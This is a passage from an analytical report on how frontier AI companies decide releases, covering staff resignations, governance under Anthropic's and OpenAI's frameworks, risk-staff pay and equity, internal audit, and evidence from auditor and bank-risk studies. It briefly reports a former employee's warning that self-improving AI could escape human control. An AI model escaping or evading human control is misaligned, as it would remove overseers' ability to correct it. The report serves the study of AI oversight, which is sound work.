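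OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

Recent evidence supported this reply. In the same week, according to Constantin, OpenAI shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Cancelling a major launch is expensive, and a company with no regard for risk would not do it. But a failed test is an easier case than the one facing the employee in the example, whose result could be noise. The Astra decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would wait two weeks to find out.

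### Whether safety staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, many of whom he had trained or influenced. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the reasons to leave are stronger, because safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes has to help make the next model easier to ship.

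Coxon told Time about an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among the colleagues who stayed, in which people accept that the race will happen and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Bengio quotes this description and recognises the pattern in himself. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to go on with work he loved. He is open about his own interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is building AI meant to be safe by design, and he tells his readers that it needs people like them.

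Departures can remove the people most likely to object. Suppose four of a team's ten assessors would ask for a delay when a test is unclear. If three of those four resign, the share who would ask drops from 40% to 14%, and the one who remains has nobody to back them up. A manager who wants a quick signature could then get one more easily without pressuring anyone. Leike seems to have had a similar concern when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he told those who stayed that he was counting on them to "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

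Which side is right depends largely on how much power risk staff have. If assessors can delay a release until the evidence is available, the company becomes more dangerous each time a careful one leaves. If management can overrule them without giving a reason, their presence may mainly reassure customers and regulators, and Bengio's argument is much stronger. The answer could differ between companies, or between teams at the same company. Benton's move to METR is a third option, since it keeps a knowledgeable critic close to the companies without being employed by them.

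Leaving and speaking out can also achieve something that staying does not. Coxon's posts set off a wider debate, during which Amodei published his plan and the heads of the AI companies signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump. The timing suggests that the posts helped, but it is hard to know how much, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already given everyone involved a reason to act.

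### What a departure can prove

People who leave often make claims about a company's culture and about the danger of its models in the same paragraph, but the two kinds of claim need different evidence.

| Person | Claim about culture | Claim about model risk | Evidence that could test the claim about culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | Products came before safety, and the safety team lacked computing power | Not central to the complaint | Records of computing power given to each team |
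| Coxon, 2026 | Two companies are racing irresponsibly, and staff have resigned themselves to it | Self-improving AI could escape human control | Anonymous surveys of those who stayed |
| Benton, 2026 | Competition makes every company underinvest in safety | AI smarter than any person may arrive within a couple of years | Safety budgets and staffing compared with those for research |
| Robinson, 2026 | The company relies on trial and error and rushes its launches | Failures grow as systems become more capable | Launch schedules, requests for delay and what happened to them |

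How dangerous a company's models are and how responsibly it acts are separate questions. A careful company might still build a very dangerous model, and weak models might let a careless company go years without serious consequences. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon about the danger therefore did not settle whether Anthropic handles it responsibly.

The number of public resignations is a poor measure of culture. Two companies with 200 risk staff each could both have three people resign and say publicly that the culture is broken, even if 10 staff think so at the first company and 100 at the second. Fear and unvested shares could keep the other 97 at the second company quiet.

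Financial interests also make leavers' criticism harder to judge. 爱范儿 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would be useful, but it would not tell readers whether to trust the criticism more or less. Someone who has already sold can speak honestly without losing money, while someone who still holds shares is criticising a company whose success would make them richer. A leaver who has joined a campaign group may exaggerate, but colleagues who stay, with most of their wealth in the company, have at least as much reason to see no problem.

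Readers can't see the details that would settle the argument because they are confidential. Robinson is still bound to keep OpenAI's trade secrets, so when he writes in general terms about a lack of care, a reader can't tell whether he has no worse example or is not allowed to give it. An official with the power to demand documents could ask him whether any of those 12 safety reports stated a lower risk than the people who worked on it believed, which is the question that matters most for the employee with the deadline.

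Departures can still prove particular facts. The strongest evidence comes from the oldest case, OpenAI's exit agreements, because Vox published the documents behind them and the company admitted that the clause existed, so nobody had to trust a former employee's judgment about the culture. Robinson's account is less certain, but it is stronger evidence than an outsider's opinion because he is named, watched 12 launches from inside the company, and made claims that OpenAI's records could confirm or refute. The three dismissals prove the least so far. They show that OpenAI will dismiss safety researchers over how they handle information, but not whether the public needed to know that information.

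## Where risk staff sit in AI companies and how they are paid

Whether careful assessors do more good by staying at an AI company than by leaving depends partly on whether anyone there can delay a release on their advice. The companies' safety frameworks should show who has that power. The table compares Anthropic's RSP, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Anthropic listed the July version of its RSP as current on 2 December 2026. The other four documents are older, and later versions or separate compliance documents may contain more information.

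| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the risk assessment? | The company's own subject experts | Internal safety staff | Undisclosed | Internal and outside experts, unnamed | Undisclosed |
| Who can delay a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, and the board's safety committee | An unnamed governance body, which must first accept the safety case | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Undisclosed |
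| To whom do they report? | The chief executive to the board; the officer's manager is undisclosed | The chief executive to the board | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Do they also run research or products? | The chief executive runs the whole company; the officer in December 2025 was also chief science officer | The chief executive runs the whole company | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
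| Which board body oversees the work? | The full board, alongside an outside trust | The Safety and Security Committee | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Who can overrule whom? | The board and the trust must approve certain decisions | Leadership can reject its advisers' recommendation; the board can reverse leadership | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

In April 2025, Google DeepMind described an AGI Safety Council that looks at extreme risks, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist. A second council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews projects against the company's AI principles. xAI's framework provides for "risk owners" responsible for reducing individual risks in areas such as weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it doesn't show who could stop a launch.

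Measure 8.1 of the EU Code describes a risk executive who sits outside research and products. None of the five frameworks identifies a person who clearly fits that description. Such people may exist, and the AI Office may know who they are from the frameworks that signatories send it.

### A release decision at Anthropic

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. An employee who assessed risks could point to that rule. Version 3 relies more on judgment, so the assessor mostly has to persuade two executives.

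Anthropic changed course partly because its thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Unclear results like the employee's are therefore an ordinary problem at Anthropic.

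The current policy, version 3.4, centres on Risk Reports, in which the company sets out how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. The employee's doubt would have to get through six stages.

1. Anthropic decides whether the launch needs a new analysis. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each model. Between reports, the RSP requires a published analysis of a newly released model only if the company determines that it is significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. If the answer is no, the doubt could get lost here.
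2. Subject experts carry out the assessment and draft the report. The employee can write "not yet known" at this point, although nothing in the RSP stops a later editor from softening it.
3. The company asks for internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence. An objection has its best chance here, because the feedback travels with the report.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read both and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They don't have to answer the objection.
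5. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, receive the decision, the report and the feedback. The objection is now on record with people who could act on it, but they see it after the approval, when the model may already be on sale.
6. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. If the employee is not one of them, it may be hard to find out whether the objection survived.

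In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic made a stronger commitment for the third stage, promising that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each report. It now commits only to seeking comprehensive feedback, so the comments could all come from people who work for the same manager as the drafters. The policy's changelog lists the use of internal feedback as one of three points revised in April 2026, but Anthropic's web page about the revision describes two clarifications and some smaller edits for style and clarity, without mentioning feedback.

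The sixth stage has also changed. Until July 2026, the policy promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. They now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic reasonably explains that some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. But the policy relies on employees with the full report to object if the public version leaves out something important. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May, according to a company profile by Palazzolo for The Information, so 200 readers would be about 7% of the staff.

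The process is weakest when a model launches between two Risk Reports. The RSP describes drafting, feedback and notice to the board for Risk Reports, but doesn't expressly extend those steps to the separate analysis of a single new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve the release, but company practice determines whether anyone else sees the employee's objection before Tuesday.

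Anthropic needs the agreement of both its board and the trust to go ahead when its case rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little to the danger rivals' models already create. This check is sensible, because a company in a race can almost always make that argument. But the check applies only if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, and the officer's duties include judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

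The same officer also oversees resources for the policy and is among those who receive reports that the company has broken it. Jared Kaplan, who held the post in December 2025, is both a co-founder and the chief science officer, which makes his independence hard to judge. A founder has far less to fear from the chief executive than a hired risk officer would, and can probably refuse a launch without worrying about a bonus. But a founder who is also a senior scientist has helped to build the models and owns a large share of the company that sells them.

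Above the two executives, control is divided. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the company intends the trustees to have no financial interest in it. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Employees get a class of shares that vote only on limited questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, people with a large financial stake in the company can override trustees who are meant to have none.

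### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 separates advice from the final decision. If the employee worked there, the same doubt would take this route:

1. Safety staff test the model and report on its capabilities and, if it is dangerous enough, on its safeguards. The employee can record the unclear result in that report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence. It can ask for more testing, so it could recommend the two extra weeks. The framework provides for a record of the group's decision and reasoning, but it does not expressly require the group to record a minority view.
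3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

Disagreement is most likely to go unreported at the second stage. If seven members of the group want to launch and two want to wait, leadership may receive a recommendation to launch without learning that two members disagreed. Leadership also appoints the members, which may make them reluctant to give unwelcome recommendations.

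If the group recommends a delay and leadership launches anyway, the record should show it. That is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, in which the officer helps make the decision and any disagreement with the chief executive may stay private. But Anthropic's officer, unlike OpenAI's advisers, seems to have a veto. Under the RSP, each Risk Report goes to both executives for approval, which suggests that either could block it, though the text doesn't explain what happens if they disagree.

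OpenAI's board committee also has a clearer power to act before a release. The company announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and not an OpenAI executive. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he sat on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company and could observe meetings of the company's own board. Soon afterwards, he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, citing confidentiality.

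A part-time committee can use its power only if it hears about a problem. It would learn of the employee's doubt from the group's records, from Compliance if the employee raised a formal concern, or because a member asked. Directors who see only the final recommendation for a Tuesday launch have little reason to ask whether somebody wanted to repeat a test.

### What is known about pay

None of the five companies has published rules for paying its risk staff. Outsiders can't tell whether an assessor's bonus depends on launches, who proposes that bonus, or whether risk staff receive shares on the same terms as the people whose work they assess. The available evidence is about senior people.

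In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The salary is high enough to attract people with other options. The equity means that the person who leads the assessment of these risks gains financially when the company's value rises.

Anthropic's filing gives details for only two of the co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, because the company does not count the other five as executive officers. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that most of the 2025 total was in stock. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) gives figures that add up to about $14 million, again mostly stock and options. Each Amodei's salary rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. They also received share awards that year, which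 pay out quarterly after the company goes public, as long as they stay.

Kaplan does not appear in the pay tables, but Gerut infers from matching share counts that all seven founders got the same awards. Each holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, including options. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, valuing it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, each founder's stake is worth roughly $19 billion to $20 billion, ignoring the cost of exercising options.

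If news of a delayed model lowered the share price by 1%, Kaplan would lose about $200 million on paper, far more than any launch bonus could pay. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding. Excluding the pledged shares, Kaplan's loss would still be about $40 million. These figures don't show that the money affects Kaplan's judgment, and someone with $19 billion may care very little about another $200 million. An ordinary assessor with shares worth a few years' salary could care more about a much smaller loss.

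SpaceX, which owns xAI, explicitly rewards Elon Musk, xAI's most senior manager, for growth. Before going public in June 2026, it gave him two awards totalling 1.3 billion restricted shares. Both depend on SpaceX's market value, but one also requires a colony on Mars and the other requires data centres in space. Musk's pay does not determine what xAI's assessors earn, but they know that he stands to gain from SpaceX's growth.

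The value of employees' shares probably depends most on a single model at companies that do little except AI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising, so delaying one model should have less effect on the value of an assessor's shares there. The assessor could still feel pressure from colleagues, a manager or the prospect of a bonus.

### Whether shares also reward caution

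One argument for paying risk staff in shares is that it makes them more careful. Shares lose value after a disaster, so an assessor who owns them has a reason to prevent one. An employee usually keeps a bonus even if the model causes harm a year later.

How far that argument goes depends on what caution costs. Suppose waiting or cancelling lowers the share price by a fraction *g*, and a disaster would lower it by a fraction *L*. If caution reduces the chance of a disaster by *d*, a shareholder gains on average from being careful when

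*d* × *L* > *g*, or *d* > *g* / *L*.

The number of shares cancels out of the formula because doubling an assessor's shares doubles what is at stake on both sides, which leaves the better choice unchanged. The figures below are illustrative.

| Choice | Caution pays if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than (shares would fall 80%) | The same, if shares would fall only 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a launch by two weeks, costing 0.2% of the share price | 0.25 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
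| Cancel a launch, costing 2% of the share price | 2.5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

The argument has some force for the employee who wants two weeks to repeat a test. If the test could lead to a fix that lowers the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, a purely selfish shareholder should want the delay, provided a disaster would make the share price fall sharply. The argument is much weaker for cancelling a launch. A 1% chance of an accident that would kill thousands of people would not make cancelling profitable for shareholders, even if the accident would cut the share price by 80%.

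Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The formula also assumes that the assessor still owns the shares when the disaster happens. An assessor who expects to sell within a year would gain from the launch and may sell before the share price falls.

A rule on when staff can sell shares would reduce that last problem. *anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post ipo*, a summary of reporting by The Information, describes talks about making all Anthropic employees sell on schedules fixed in advance. Companies normally reserve such schedules for executives and some finance and legal staff. The schedules would stop an assessor from selling quickly after seeing an alarming test result, but the assessor could still lose money if the share price fell after an honest report. It was unclear from the reporting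 whether Anthropic had made a final decision.

A recent event suggests that a company may disclose bad news even when it has a lot of money at stake. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic announced around the time of its share sale that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A company that cared only about its share price would have preferred to wait. But investors may read such an announcement as a sign of a powerful model, so it is hard to know whether the disclosure hurt the company.

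Anthropic treats share ownership as a conflict of interest for outsiders. Its RSP bars people who review Risk Reports for an outside organisation, and everyone above them in their reporting chain, from having any financial interest in the company. The RSP sets no such rule for the people inside Anthropic who write and approve the reports. The company could hardly ban its founders from holding shares, but it could pay assessors in cash or in an asset that doesn't depend on its success. That might make the jobs less attractive unless the cash payments were generous.

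### Proposals for internal audit

An internal audit team, the third line in the three lines model, could give the board an independent account of how the launch decision was made, which neither the employee nor the executives who approve the launch can do. Schuett argues that such a team could also find ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. At Anthropic, the employee could then report concerns to someone other than the officer who approved the release.

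Schuett accepts three limits. Audits add friction, because people who could be testing models have to find records and answer questions. Senior managers can capture the auditors, which at a founder-led company might happen through admiration as easily as through pressure. The benefit also depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. An auditor trained in finance could confirm that staff had run a test and signed the form without noticing that the test was too easy.

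*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical design and compares three things that auditors could examine.

| Subject of the audit | Examples | Cost | Friction with releases | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters that block harmful answers | High | High | Quickly |
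| The systems around it | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Medium | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, powers to override | Low | Low | Slowest |

Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings soon go out of date as new ways around safeguards emerge. Many companies already pay outside specialists to do this. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of similar checks on governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Governance is also the cheapest of the three to audit, and it covers the employee's main concern, which is what happens to an objection between the first draft and the board.

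An audit team can be in-house, external or a mixture of the two. The paper favours a mixture, led by a chief audit executive who works for the company and brings in outside specialists. The internal staff could see the most sensitive material, while the outsiders would add expertise and make the findings more credible. An entirely external team would be easier to regard as independent, but sharing secrets with it carries a greater security risk.

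How often auditors check should depend on what they are checking. When Gomez and colleagues were writing, major models appeared roughly every 110 days, so about three would be released between yearly audits. A yearly check might be enough for the duties of a board committee, which change less often. More frequent reviews or continuous monitoring would suit access controls and model tests better, but would cause more interruptions.

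Auditors' access to information may matter most. The paper describes four kinds of information: policies and organisation charts; internal reports and procedures; interviews, incident records and test results; and technical material such as logs and code. Auditors with only the first kind would learn that Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but they would need the second and third to discover that an employee had asked for two more weeks and nobody had replied. To protect secrets, a company could give auditors different levels of clearance, let them read files only in a secure room, or end their access after a fixed time.

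No AI developer is publicly known to have built an internal audit team of this kind for catastrophic risk. Alphabet and Meta have corporate internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do, but their AI safety frameworks give those auditors no stated role. Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require companies to have internal audit.

Anthropic has partial substitutes. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and, roughly once a year, an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The outside review does not assess whether the conclusions were right.

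In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that an early self-review had found one round of tests finished three days late and some tests missing basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between test rounds from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush. Both the disclosure and the longer interval were sensible, but Anthropic itself decided how much its failures to meet its own standard mattered. An internal auditor could have given the board a second opinion on how serious they were.

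## What field studies show about paying and placing people who judge risk

The best evidence on whether pay changes how people report risk comes from factories and banks, where researchers could compare what assessors wrote with what turned out to be true.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements.

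Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that were due for such audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
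2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

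Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, often placing them just below it.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

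Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average is sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

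The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened plants with closure or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Which parts of the reform can be separated

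The plants received the first three changes (random assignment, central payment and repeat measurement) together, so the experiment can't show how much each achieved alone. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work in isolation. An auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if they weren't randomly assigned.

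The effect of accuracy pay is easier to isolate because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so another change that season could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that repeat measurement improves accuracy. When the researchers began surprise checks at plants under the old system, recently checked audit firms reported more accurately at such plants.

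Higher pay alone would probably have done little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Similarly, in the example of the employee with the Tuesday deadline, the chance of detection matters as much as the bonus.

### Loan officers who rated risk under different pay

Auditors who report measurements they never took are knowingly dishonest. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015), an experiment with bank loan officers, found that pay can also affect judgments that are less obviously dishonest.

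The researchers asked 206 loan officers in India to assess real applications from small businesses. A bank had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which loans had defaulted. Each session contained four loans that performed, one that defaulted and one application the bank had refused. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions under randomly assigned pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | What it rewarded | Main result |
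|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives (the baseline) | 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, 10 for refusing any loan, nothing for approving one that defaulted | Officers approved about 71% of applications |
| Strong incentives | A reward for approving good loans and a penalty for approving bad ones | Officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that defaulted |
| Volume bonus | Payment for every approval | Approvals rose by about 8 percentage points, including approvals of bad loans |

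Strong incentives also led officers to read more of each file and raised the bank's profit by $149 to $176 per approved loan, or nearly 3% of the median loan.

The officers' risk ratings are more relevant to AI companies than their approvals. Each officer scored every applicant's credit risk, and the researchers stressed that the scores did not affect pay. Officers on the volume bonus still rated applicants as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the paper's main results, although its introduction gives a maximum of 0.3.

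Cole and colleagues offer three explanations. The officers may have looked less hard and so found fewer warning signs. They may have wanted to avoid approving a loan they had rated badly. Or they may have persuaded themselves that the loans were safe. Whatever the reason, a bank that relied on those ratings would have thought its loans safer when its bonus scheme was making them riskier. An AI company that judged its pay scheme by its assessors' reports could make the same mistake.

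The experiment also gives some reason to doubt two popular remedies. Paying the incentives three months late reduced the officers' screening effort by 5% to 14%. Giving them 200 rupees at the start, which they could lose through bad decisions, had only modest effects.

The stakes were small, about one and a half times an hour's wage per session, and no new loan depended on the answers. The officers were first-line staff who made the lending decision themselves, so they resemble a research lead more than an independent assessor. But Cole and colleagues cite similar evidence from ordinary banking. Agarwal and Ben-David studied a US bank that changed its pay scheme and found that volume incentives led to more risk-taking and worse loans.

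### Risk officers at US banks

Neither experiment tested whether it helps to give risk staff a higher rank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study that appeared in a journal the following year, examined this at 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index from six facts, mostly taken from public filings:

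- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk, which the study defines as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method.

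In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with high scores held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. In the later version, this link was no longer statistically significant once they controlled more fully for bank size. That weakens the simplest explanation of the findings, that powerful risk officers kept their banks away from those securities.

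It is hard to show that promoting a risk officer makes a bank take fewer risks, because a cautious bank may do both even if the promotion has no effect. The banks with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian crisis had lower scores in later years and did not raise them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk changes slowly and may shape its risk function.

Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in attitude, and the link with tail risk remained. But a bank's attitude can change, as when new leaders arrive after a bad year and both cut risk and strengthen the risk function. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also predicted each bank's score from the rise in scores at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. The link held again, though this test assumes that whatever moved those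 other banks had no separate effect on the bank's later risk. They conclude that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result, but accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

The index is also a better measure of status than of independence. None of its six items covers who sets the risk officer's bonus or who can dismiss the officer. Having a chief risk officer also stopped distinguishing the banks, since only 40% had one in 1994 but all of them did by 2008. When the index was split into parts, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with the quality of the board committee, not with the officer's relative pay. Neither part alone predicted tail risk when each bank was compared with itself over the longer period.

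This evidence is a reason to look at the board committee as well when an AI company appoints a chief risk officer to satisfy the EU Code, but it only weakly suggests that the appointment itself will reduce risk.

### Pay rules for control staff at banks

Bank regulators acted before this research was available. The *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*, published in April 2009 by the Financial Stability Forum, which became the Financial Stability Board (FSB), require financial and risk control staff to be independent and have appropriate authority. Their pay must not depend on the business areas they oversee and must reflect the importance of their work. The FSB added implementation standards in September 2009.

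The forum gave two reasons for the rule on control staff. If their pay depends heavily on short-term results, they lose their independence. If their pay is too low, the bank may hire people who are not good enough, and colleagues may not respect their authority. Control staff also help produce the risk measures a bank uses to adjust everyone else's bonuses, so a distorted measure can affect pay across the bank.

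Under these principles, people in front-line business areas should have no influence on the pay of risk-control staff. The manager who promised the Tuesday launch therefore could not propose the employee's bonus. The principles also make the board responsible for overseeing the pay system, because senior executives face many pressures, especially in a boom.

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive similarly requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business areas they control perform. Under a related EU regulation, control functions typically include risk management, compliance and internal audit. The European Banking Authority's updated guidance on bank pay has applied since 31 December 2021 (*EBA publishes its final revised Guidelines on sound remuneration policies*, 2021).

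The forum based its principles on surveys, expert opinion and the experience of the crisis, not on experiments. But the Gujarat results support their central idea, that people should not control the pay of those who assess them.

### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company could adopt the bank rule on bonuses fairly easily. Someone outside research and products would set the assessors' pay, and launches would not affect it. Equity is harder, because shares would still tie the assessors' pay to the business they oversee.

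Rewarding accuracy is harder still, because AI risk staff get much less feedback than the people in these studies.

| Assessor | What they judge | When the truth becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor | The level of a pollutant | After a repeat measurement, usually within weeks |
| Loan officer | Whether a borrower will repay | Over 90% of defaults came within five months |
| Bank risk officer | The chance of large losses | Partly on bad trading days, fully only in a crisis |
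| AI risk assessor | The chance that a model helps cause a catastrophe | Possibly never |

Suppose each release has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, but the assessor writes 0.1%. After 12 releases, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.99^12, or about 89%. If the assessor had been right, it would be about 99%. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of which figure is correct. At a true risk of 1%, it would take about 300 releases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, or about 90 years with a release every 110 days.

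Paying a bonus whenever events did not contradict an estimate would make matters worse, because an assessor who always wrote "low risk" would collect it after 99 releases out of 100. The Financial Stability Forum warned of the same problem at banks, where pay based purely on outcomes encourages people to risk rare but large losses, especially if they expect to leave soon. Delaying the bonus for a few years would not solve this when the expected wait for a catastrophe is much longer.

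But much of an assessor's work can have a check like the one in Gujarat. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the safety tests on the same version of the model, without warning the assessor, and compare the results with the assessor's report. It could also look for runs that the assessor left out. The company could reward assessors for results that others can reproduce, without tying pay to their final judgment of how dangerous the model is.

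Such checks would catch an assessor who hid the unclear result before the Tuesday launch, but not a test that measured danger poorly. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit and a standard measurement method for each pollutant, whereas two AI assessors might rerun the same flawed test and agree. If the company also paid them for agreeing on the final judgment, they would have a reason to guess each other's answer instead of thinking independently.

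Random assignment would also be difficult inside one company, because a developer may have only a few people who can assess the risk of biological weapons. The researchers in Gujarat could draw on dozens of audit firms. The developer could still stop the launch manager from choosing who does the assessment.

In some businesses, it is very hard to match pay to risk. The Financial Stability Forum concluded that if a bank can't assess how well its employees perform in such a business, it probably can't fully assess the business's risks either, and may wish to limit its exposure. An AI company in that position has a reason to be more cautious about the release, however it pays its assessors.

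## How regulators examined culture at Commonwealth Bank and Boeing

A supervisor can check a bank's pay rules by reading contracts, but has to go into the company and ask staff to find out whether they dare to object. Since April 2014, bank supervisors have had a framework for this in the Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture*. In later inquiries at Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, and at Boeing, thousands of employees were asked similar questions.

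### The 2014 guidance and the EU Code

The guidance offers supervisors four indicators of a sound risk culture:

- tone from the top, meaning what leaders communicate and how they behave
- accountability, so that people know which risks they own and what happens if they neglect them
- communication and challenge, so that staff can question a decision
- incentives, including pay and promotion

Under the guidance, supervisors also look at how a bank's board assesses culture, and whether the bank can define its own culture and find the gaps in it.

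Three of these indicators match the first three in Measure 8.3 of the EU Code, in the same order. The Code leaves accountability out of that list but covers much of it in Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for what. It also adds the independence of staff to the item on incentives. Although the lists are similar, no public source appears to show that the Code borrowed from the FSB. The European Central Bank's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) does refer to FSB guidance in its introduction.

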